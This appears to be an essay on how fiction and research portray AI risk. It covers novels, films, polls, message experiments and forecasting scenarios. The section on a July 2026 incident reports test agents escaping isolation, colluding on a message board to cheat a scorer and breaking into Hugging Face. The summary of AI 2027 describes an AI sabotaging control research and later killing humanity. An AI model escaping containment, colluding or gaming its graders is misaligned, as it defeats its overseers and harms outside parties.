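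McEwan's Adam shows readers that giving a machine good values doesn't settle whose side it should take in a family. But Adam is too honest to spare people's feelings, which is nearly the opposite of a chatbot's fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered and agreed with users too much. Someone who learned about AI from McEwan would be on guard against harsh honesty, and might welcome a machine that told Miranda she had done nothing wrong.

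Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* is more useful on imitation. Klara is companion to a sick girl, Josie, whose mother secretly plans for Klara to take Josie's place if Josie dies. Klara studies how Josie walks and talks, and believes for a time that she could replace her. She finally decides that what made Josie special was in the people who loved her, so no copy could reproduce it. Klara also sees a beggar and his dog revive in the sunshine and concludes that the Sun heals the sick. Real learning systems make this kind of mistake when they treat a coincidence in their data as a rule.

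The main distortion in *Klara and the Sun* is that Klara's manufacturer disappears from the story once the family has bought her. A real AI companion stays connected to a company that can change it overnight. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users said they had lost a partner.

Spike Jonze's *Her* has a similar gap. Late in the film, Theodore learns that Samantha, his operating system, is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. No other scene in these works shows so well that a conversation can feel private to the user while the same system holds thousands of others. But Samantha leaves because she has outgrown people, whereas OpenAI decided to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. The removal distressed users who were attached to the model, and the company soon brought it back for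 paying subscribers. The film is also wrong about work, since Theodore earns his living by writing other people's love letters, which a language model can now do in seconds.

In *Companion* (2025), a horror comedy by Drew Hancock, Iris thinks she is Josh's girlfriend, but she is a robot he adjusts from a phone app that includes a setting for her intelligence. He has tampered with her safety limits so that she will kill a rich man whose money he wants. A human is therefore responsible for the violence, which avoids the problem Emily Bender complained of to Boyle. But the film is misleading about who is in danger. Iris is conscious, and the audience wants her to escape from her owner. With today's AI companions, the company controls most of the settings and the customer is usually the vulnerable one.

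### Imitations of the dead, and robots at work

In "Hotel Reverie", a *Black Mirror* episode from April 2025, a company uses AI to remake an old romantic film as a simulation. Brandy, a living star, enters it and acts opposite a digital copy of Dorothy, the dead actress who played the heroine. The episode is perceptive about the business behind the copy, which exists because a studio needs money, though nobody can ask Dorothy for consent. When the company restores the simulation to an earlier point, the copy forgets that it loved Brandy.

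The episode goes wrong when the copy leaves the script and recovers Dorothy's private memories, as if her films had stored them. A language model that imitates a dead person has only the records it receives, and it fills the gaps with plausible inventions. Chiang told TIME that the usual word for such inventions, "hallucination", wrongly implies a mind that has sensations. He prefers "confabulation", the term for when people unknowingly make something up to cover a lapse of memory. This matters in mourning because a daughter who asks an imitation of her father whether he forgave her will get an answer that didn't come from him.

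Annalee Newitz's novella *Automatic Noodle* (2025) is about work. Robots in a future San Francisco are abandoned in a kitchen that cooked only for delivery apps, so they open their own noodle restaurant. Hostile strangers then post large numbers of bad reviews. Readers will recognise the absent owners and the power of online ratings, and can learn something about how a small business depends on platforms it doesn't control.

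Like Čapek's robots, Newitz's stand for exploited workers, and they are likeable. Taken literally, though, the story directs the reader's sympathy to the machines, while in a real automated kitchen the owner keeps the savings and the cook loses the job. This is a practical example of Anders's problem, because robots are a powerful metaphor for labour, but companies are now selling machines to replace workers.

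### Science-fiction realism

The Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan (also published as Stanley Chen) writes about the present through stories set slightly in the future. In the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese science fiction is having more than a moment*, he calls himself a "science-fiction realist", a term he took from the older writer Zheng Wenguang. He compares the genre to a hall of mirrors, where people see themselves distorted and so notice more clearly where they stand. He lists climate change, political failure and AI among his subjects, and he believes fiction can change people's minds about them.

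Wired (2021) describes an early Chen story, "The Fish of Lijiang", in which a depressed office worker takes a holiday in a town where the sky, the fish and even the passage of time are artificial. His novel *Waste Tide* (2013) is about the migrant workers who sort the world's discarded electronics. *Images of Alternative Chinese Futures*, a scholarly essay on Chen, quotes his remark that an "unbridgeable chasm" separates people's sense of personal failure from the display of national prosperity, and his stories of the future are about people living with that contrast. He brings the same interest in ordinary people to AI. He told the Centre for Science Futures that countries and cultures don't share one set of values for machines to follow, and that anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists should help shape AI alongside engineers.

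Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, writes to make readers look up at the stars, according to China Daily's *Written in the stars* (2025). He told Blair (2017), in *A message from author*, that his science fiction "is not intended to critique reality", although he admires H. G. Wells for showing that the genre can reflect it. Yet *The Three-Body Problem* opens in the Cultural Revolution, and according to The New Yorker's *Liu Cixin’s War of the Worlds*, his quick sketches of Chinese social types give his fiction "the texture of reality" but take away some emotional depth.

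Liu has praised Chen's work, calling *Waste Tide* "the pinnacle of near-future science fiction", according to RADII's *Author Stanley Chen on Collaborating with AI*. Their methods suit different parts of AI risk. Chen's works for harms to particular people, such as a worker whose skill loses its value. Liu's trilogy gives humanity about four centuries' notice of an invasion by a stronger civilisation, then follows the denial, the defeatism and the bad plans. A writer could not find that story by observing how people use chatbots in 2026.

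### William Gibson moves to the present

William Gibson set *Neuromancer* (1984) decades ahead, then moved steadily closer to his own time. His 1990s novels take place in the near future, and *Pattern Recognition* (2003) and the two books that followed are each set in the year before he wrote them, according to The Paris Review's *The Art of Fiction No. 211*. In *William Gibson Future Perfect* (Gibson and Edmonson), he says he had begun to feel that he "no longer knew how weird the world was" and wanted to get back in touch with it.

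Topical fiction can date quickly. Gibson told Lim, in *Think Different*, that he was about 100 pages into *Pattern Recognition* on 10 September 2001. When he returned to the book a couple of weeks later, after the 11 September attacks, his heroine's past no longer fit the real world, and he had to revise what he had written. A novelist writing about AI in 2026 has the same problem, as does James Cameron with his *Terminator* script.

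Setting a story in the future protects it less from becoming dated than it seems to. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2004), Gibson notes that *Neuromancer* has no mobile phones and says that any recognisable future starts to look quaint as soon as its author has finished. He told Boing Boing (2011) that science fiction's record of predicting the future is "quite shabby". An out-of-date novel about the present is of little use as a warning, but it at least records what people felt at the time, such as what it was like to talk to a chatbot for the first time.

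Writers who focus closely on what machines can do now also risk treating current limits as permanent. When *Neuromancer* came out, a more scientifically minded writer told Gibson that his digital world could never exist because there would never be enough bandwidth. Gibson knew too little about computers to worry about this, and bandwidth grew enormously. A writer who takes up Chiang's suggestion and builds a story on the failings of language models could make the same mistake about the limits of 2026.

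Topical fiction can also turn into a lecture. Gibson distrusts stories that "smell of homework". The risk is high with a subject like credit scoring, where the harm is statistical and an author may be tempted to have a character recite the figures. An educational purpose did not seem to make dramas less persuasive in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed. But in many of those experiments the researchers supplied the audience, whereas a novelist has to attract readers and keep them reading.

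Gibson returned to writing about the future in *The Peripheral* (2014) and told The Rumpus (2015) that he had forgotten how much extra work it takes to build one. He found the chapters set in a slightly altered rural America "delightfully easy". Convenience alone will draw some writers towards the present, leaving fewer stories like *Neuromancer* about dangers that haven't appeared yet. In that novel, an AI called Wintermute recruits criminals for a break-in that will free it from the limits its makers imposed.

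### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got past their isolation, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They also entered parts of OpenAI's own research network and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

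OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' records on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They worked at the company for six days in total (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only seven days of activity and excluded whether the company's safeguards had been adequate.

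The reason for the attack would seem weak in a thriller. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

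A novel describing this incident would have been anticipatory fiction in 2020. AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and divided up the work. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, and one hesitated over an unauthorised act until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, thinks it "might be the last one we get". Yet these accounts don't depend on the agents being conscious or hating anyone, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Stories about Skynet would therefore have prepared the public poorly for this incident, though Leinster's story about the over-helpful Joe would have prepared them somewhat better.

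The incident also contains the kind of story that Chiang and Bender ask for. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, it found out that its own agents were responsible.

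Chiang's account of AI as a tool of corporate power covers only part of this. It explains why a company could run a dangerous test when other people would bear the harm, but the tool also embarrassed and endangered its owner. A novel that blamed only the executives would miss what was new about the danger, though making the agents the only villains would excuse OpenAI. In 2023 Chiang told TIME that it was "jarring" to hear people discuss a computer that makes itself superintelligent as though it would really happen. The July agents did nothing of that kind, so the incident doesn't refute him, but it shows that AI can act against its maker's wishes on a large scale without being superintelligent.

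It also makes it harder for readers to check the story against their own experience, which is one advantage of writing about the present. The model behind most of the July activity was a research system that OpenAI had not released, and the public knows about it only from what OpenAI and its chosen investigators published. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, so a novelist telling this story has to make them up.

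## Do stories of future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

One objection to anticipatory fiction is that it distracts people from the harms AI already causes. According to this distraction claim, people can only worry so much, so a story that makes them more worried about extinction will make them less worried about biased decisions, fraud or lost jobs. Ted Chiang makes a narrower version of the objection when he complains that talk of superhuman machines hides the power of technology companies.

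The claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023, when well-known scientists and company heads were warning about extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debate about risk, quotes an editorial in Nature that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the 2020 interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, some scholars had already said that stories about superintelligence matter but may distract from the pressing issues of the day. One thought that vivid thought experiments make the dangers of superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

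Stories about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms only if they make people more concerned about extinction and, as a result, less concerned about present harms. The second effect isn't inevitable. People might instead worry less about something unrelated, such as crime, or worry more overall.

### Whose attention?

A reader can easily worry about bias, fraud and extinction on the same day, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. An experiment on readers therefore can't show whether talk of extinction pushes other subjects out of the news or off a government's agenda.

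*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. The review treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

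The two films that reached a president give little support to the claim that stories of future catastrophe distract from present harms. *WarGames*, a story about nuclear catastrophe, led officials to work on ordinary computer security. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 followed months of public warnings about extinction, but it still dealt with discrimination, fraud and jobs.

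### Five headlines about extinction

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

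They randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. The fourth saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

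Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several things, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the last experiment.

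The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with those from the group that saw no headlines.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Reliable after adjustment for many tests? |
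|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

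The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by luck.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur in June. The June experiment is the better guide because it was larger and each person rated every statement in a category, rather than one chosen at random as in May. The published significance levels imply that, in June, the average fall in ratings of the likelihood or impact of immediate harms was unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points out of ten. In February, the headlines about extinction even made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes other bad news about it more believable.

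Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were "much more worried about present risks". That goes a little beyond the ratings, because people gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact. It is odd that human extinction and biased decisions received similar scores, and this suggests that the scale did not capture how bad people thought each outcome would be.

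None of the material in these experiments was fiction. A headline takes seconds to read and has no characters. A novel might have a stronger effect because readers spend days with it, or a weaker one because they know it is invented. Participants also answered questions straight after reading, so the experiments can't show the effect of seeing such warnings every week for years.

Another weakness of ratings as a test of the claim is that people can give every danger a nine on a ten-point scale without having to choose between them. The experiments are good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make people think present harms are unimportant, but weaker evidence about which problem people would put first if they had only one vote or one free evening to give.

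### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have repeated these experiments with stories yet. The closest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which 97 Americans read a packet of alarming articles between January and May 2026. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety tests work. The study also tested whether their beliefs about AI replacing human workers and human contact had changed. The data fitted no change about seven times better than a change, as measured by Bayes factors.

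This agrees only loosely with Hoes and Gilardi. The questions about work covered whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it, but not whether they feared for their jobs. The alarming articles also had no comparison group, and the result on whether the packet made readers more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

The summer of 2026 was a kind of natural test, because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and a series of warnings from inside the industry put loss of control in the news. In March, before any of this, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the figure at 53%, a difference well within the margin of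 error. By then, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If that concern had displaced everyday worries, the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives should have fallen more.

In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table lists three other dangers for which the poll reported answers by party.

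| Share seeing a high risk of | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Democrats are the party most worried about both extinction and inequality, which is the opposite of what we would expect if one worry displaced the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this has changed most among liberals since 2023, rising from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. This doesn't prove that one worry increases the other. Democrats may have both because they are more suspicious of technology companies, or of anything a Republican government leaves unregulated.

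The polls also bear on Chiang's version of the claim. Although the public had heard a great deal about rogue machines, 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% said the reverse.

Polls like these can't separate the effect of talk about catastrophe from the effects of everything else that happened. The break-ins were also present harms, so a person who fears hacking by AI may be thinking of what happened in July or of some future machine. It is therefore hard to say which kind of worry the summer's news increased.

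### Messages that move people to act

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take AI risk seriously, produced the paper with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

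A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages at random and chose the most and least compelling. Researchers use this method, called maximum difference scaling, because it stops people from calling everything important.

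Jobs came first and children second, and the three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the paper's results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested them on messages about AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After* worked, since they count the film as a success in mobilising people against nuclear weapons. They suggest that many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But opinions on arms policy hardly changed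 after the broadcast, so the film may have been less successful than they claim.

Google search data are consistent with the message test. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, even around the open letters and summits. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. News about one family seems to have drawn public interest that expert statements did not, though Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile.

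The test's limits matter when applying it to fiction. It ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. It has no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether a warning about extinction moves anyone. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about losing their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so the winning theme may produce fewer letters to representatives than participants predicted.

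One of the less popular messages was a one-sentence story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did badly enough to lower the average for mental health. This is weak evidence about novels, because a single sentence gives readers no time to care about the speaker.

The paper is also openly a campaign document. It argues that the public must be mobilised and presents the message test as confirming a strategy it has already defended. But its bias does not come from indifference to catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they still want to prevent extinction. They favour messages about jobs and children because they hope the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing before release and outside audits, will also protect against catastrophe. They concede that campaigns could win age limits for chatbots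 and get no further.

### Worry is different from action

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether a warning about one danger reduces worry about another, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked which danger people would act on. A woman might rate the risk to jobs at eight out of ten and the risk of extinction at four. If a warning about extinction raised that four to a five and her rating for jobs stayed at eight, it would not have distracted her from jobs. If a campaigner then asked which danger would make her phone her representative, she would still say jobs.

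For writers, this removes one of the stronger objections to anticipatory fiction, at least for now. A novelist who writes about a superhuman machine probably isn't making readers indifferent to biased credit models. But a campaigner who funds a film to gather petition signatures has some reason to choose a story about a present harm to someone's job or child.

Near harms may have an advantage partly because of how writers present distant ones. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story, with a language model's help, in which a remote problem disrupted their own lives. The problem was a cut in funding for medical training in one experiment and a cyberattack on satellites in another. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the danger feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in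 the second; it raised support for policies by only 0.16 in the first and by 0.54 in the second.

Neither topic was AI risk, but the result suggests that a writer can make a danger feel close even if nobody has experienced it. The anticipatory story about the household assistant is meant to do this by showing a takeover through one family's mortgage. The effect on policy support was uneven, however, so making a danger feel close may not be enough to build support for policy.

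A story can include more than one kind of danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The argument for safety rules that appealed to all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. A novel's plot could follow the same order. Focus groups are small, though, and Engagious tested arguments rather than stories.

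### Two matched stories

Nobody has run the experiment comparing anticipatory with present-focused stories, but it could also test the distraction claim directly. The two stories should differ as little as possible except in how capable the AI is. The experiment on medical training in *The As-If Machine* shows why. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist, but the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured. The stories differed in plot, mood and whose life they described, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

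A writer could match the two stories about the family and its household assistant by having the mother try to switch the assistant off in both, though she would succeed only in the present-focused one. The stories should have the same narrator, length and number of scenes. The writer can't match the size of the danger, because that is part of what separates the two kinds of fiction, but can match how much the reader sees the family suffer.

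Other readers should first rate how good, absorbing and frightening the drafts are, and the writer should revise them until the scores are close. The experiment would need several such pairs by different writers, and a third group that reads an unrelated story.

Besides rating each danger separately, participants would divide 100 points among problems they want the government to deal with. The list has to include problems unrelated to AI. If it contained only AI dangers, any extra points for extinction would have to come from present harms, which would look like distraction even if people cared about those harms as much as before. These invented averages show the difference.

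| Group | Extinction from AI | Present AI harms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Anticipatory story, if it doesn't distract | 12 | 20 | 68 |
| Anticipatory story, if it distracts | 12 | 13 | 75 |

The researchers should also measure behavior, such as whether people send a message to a representative. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate change, shows why. Its letters increased readers' empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to charity.

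To show that a story does not distract, the experiment must be large enough to rule out even a small fall in concern. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group (15.7/0.1²). Three groups would need about 4,700 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for the last of their experiments.

The same experiment could test whether a story about a swindled family makes readers less concerned about extinction, which would be the reverse of the distraction claim. Trippenbach and colleagues are counting on it not to, because their strategy depends on concern about jobs and children leading to protection against catastrophe.

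## How well has fiction explained AI risk when that was its purpose?

Some people who worry about AI have made fiction to explain the danger. The best-known examples are two short films and two written scenarios, all of which had to compete with the popular image of the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul".

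### Danger without malice

The argument for AI risk applies even to a machine with no inner life. Whatever aim a misaligned system has, it can usually pursue that aim better with more money, more computing power and less interference. A very capable system could therefore have a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, even if it felt nothing towards them.

Such a system makes a poor villain. Audiences understand revenge or ambition, but a machine trying to maximise a score gives an actor little to play. It also has no reason to explain itself to the hero, or to attack before it is sure of winning, so the struggle could be over before any human character noticed it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought sudden extinction might be much more probable than a war that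 human heroes win, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch."

A writer can avoid giving the machine a recognisable motive by putting the conflict among the people. In Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, a president announces a plan to a delighted audience, and the officials who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many data centres and why nobody may ask questions. The story, which won a prize in a contest described in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), gets its suspense from people following orders they don't understand. But because the plan stays mysterious, the story can't show much about how an AI comes to have the wrong aim.

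### A weapon that obeys

*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film from the Future of Life Institute, avoids the problem because its machines do what people tell them. An executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the film combines existing technologies.

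*Slaughterbots* shows clearly how cheap and anonymous killing could become if nobody had to aim the weapon. It leaves out misalignment, since the drones kill exactly the people their users chose. Someone who had seen only this film could reasonably conclude that AI is safe in the right hands, a belief that most arguments about loss of control are meant to correct.

The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) claims over 70 million views for the film and mentions awards at Cannes. Neither shows whether viewers changed their minds, and a view may last a few seconds. Young and Carpenter's experiment on killer robots can't show this either, because they ran it four years before the film came out.

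Some people called the film's scenario unrealistic, as Jones (2021) acknowledges on the institute's behalf in *Special Newsletter*. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, for example, argued in 2017 that it ignored the defences people would develop against small drones. The institute released a sequel just before a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, and the conference did not agree to negotiate a ban. That outcome is weak evidence about how persuasive the films were, because the conference works by consensus and a few governments can block a decision that most others want.

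### Television writers in need of a villain

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, which won the grand prize in the institute's 2024 contest, is about the difficulty of dramatising AI risk. The writers of a television series have to make a superintelligence the "bad guy" of their next season. The team, which includes a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning, tries to work out how and why a superintelligence would act against people.

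The characters in *Writing Doom* can raise the objections that viewers are likely to have, and the film can answer them. A monster film has no natural place for such a discussion. *Writing Doom* also uses chess to adapt the "paperclip maximiser", Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them, and one judge praised this version. The example shows that a harmless instruction can have terrible results without any ill will, which the Terminator obscures.

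But the audience hears only the objections that Shepherd chose, and she wrote the expert's answers to succeed. The contest also favored films that present superintelligence as dangerous. It asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is "and how might it threaten humanity?", so a film that presented the threat as small would hardly have answered the question. The Future Vision XPRIZE, which according to Fortune (2026) promotes "optimistic sci-fi", has the opposite bias.

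The nine judges considered more than 180 entries and liked *Writing Doom* so much that the institute added $20,000 to the prize money. One judge called it accessible to a very wide audience. But the institute had picked the judges for their knowledge of AI risk and of how to communicate it, and people who already understand an argument can't easily tell whether a newcomer would follow it.

*Writing Doom* has almost certainly reached far fewer people than *Slaughterbots*, and there seems to be no survey of its viewers. Shepherd judges its effect from anecdotes told by people who have shown it to others. She has since come to think that stories about AI, including hers, are often so gloomy that they discourage people from acting, which is close to Shannon Vallor's complaint about doomsaying. She now wants to make a film in which preventing the disaster looks exciting.

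### A forecast that reads like a story

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a month-by-month account of the near future, written by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In their launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland call themselves "highly uncertain" and hope the story will "rhyme with reality". The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

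In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, and by December the company's AI is far better than any human at every kind of mental work. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

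Readers can then choose between two endings. In one, the race goes on, each AI designs a successor that shares its aims, and robot factories spread across special economic zones. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humans stay in charge.

*AI 2027* deals with malice better than most films. The AI's aims drift away from its makers' over several generations, but it bears no one ill will. After it surpasses humans, it waits two years before acting, because it loses almost nothing by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive without people. Much of the drama comes from human decisions, especially the committee's vote. The scenario pays less attention to ordinary life and offers little help to a reader worried about a biased credit decision.

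In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland explains how the group chose between detail and likelihood. On the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, they wrote what they thought most likely. But they had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For instance, they gave the AI one specific set of final goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at "maybe 10% or 20%".

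Always choosing the most likely event would have produced a different error. Lifland gives the example of some extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out, but over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. A believable future therefore has to include some unlikely events, even though critics can call any one of them absurd.

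Readers can't easily tell which parts the authors would defend. Readers probably remember the killing of nearly everyone best, but Lifland thinks a misaligned AI that had taken control would be less than 50% likely to kill all humans, since keeping some alive would take very few of its resources. The website has a panel of forecasts beside the text and longer ones in appendices, but these help only readers who consult them.

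The authors also used the story to test their ideas. They tried to write an ending in which humanity takes as long as it needs to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. Lifland considers this a valuable discovery. Their failure may have exposed a real weakness in plans for a long pause, or it may only show that cooperation is hard to write, as Ada Palmer said of futures without empires.

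### Marking the forecast

A story that dates its predictions has an advantage over most fiction because anyone can check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, raised the figure to 75%.

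| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. This was a self-assessment, though the group admitted that some of these predictions had been easy. In February it was still unsure how well AI could hack without human help, which the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July have since made fairly clear.

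In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an account like *AI 2027* that covered the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, apart from some dates and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander wrote both that assessment and the final draft of *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Still, Kokotajlo's success is better evidence of skill than an old novel's lucky guess, because he set out to forecast and gave dates.

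None of this tests the frightening part of the story, in which AI turns against its makers. The 2025 chapters are about companies making better assistants, and a forecaster could get all of that right and still be wrong about the danger. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that "'aligned' is a claim, not a measurement," and that nobody can therefore grade the story's claims about the AI's aims yet.

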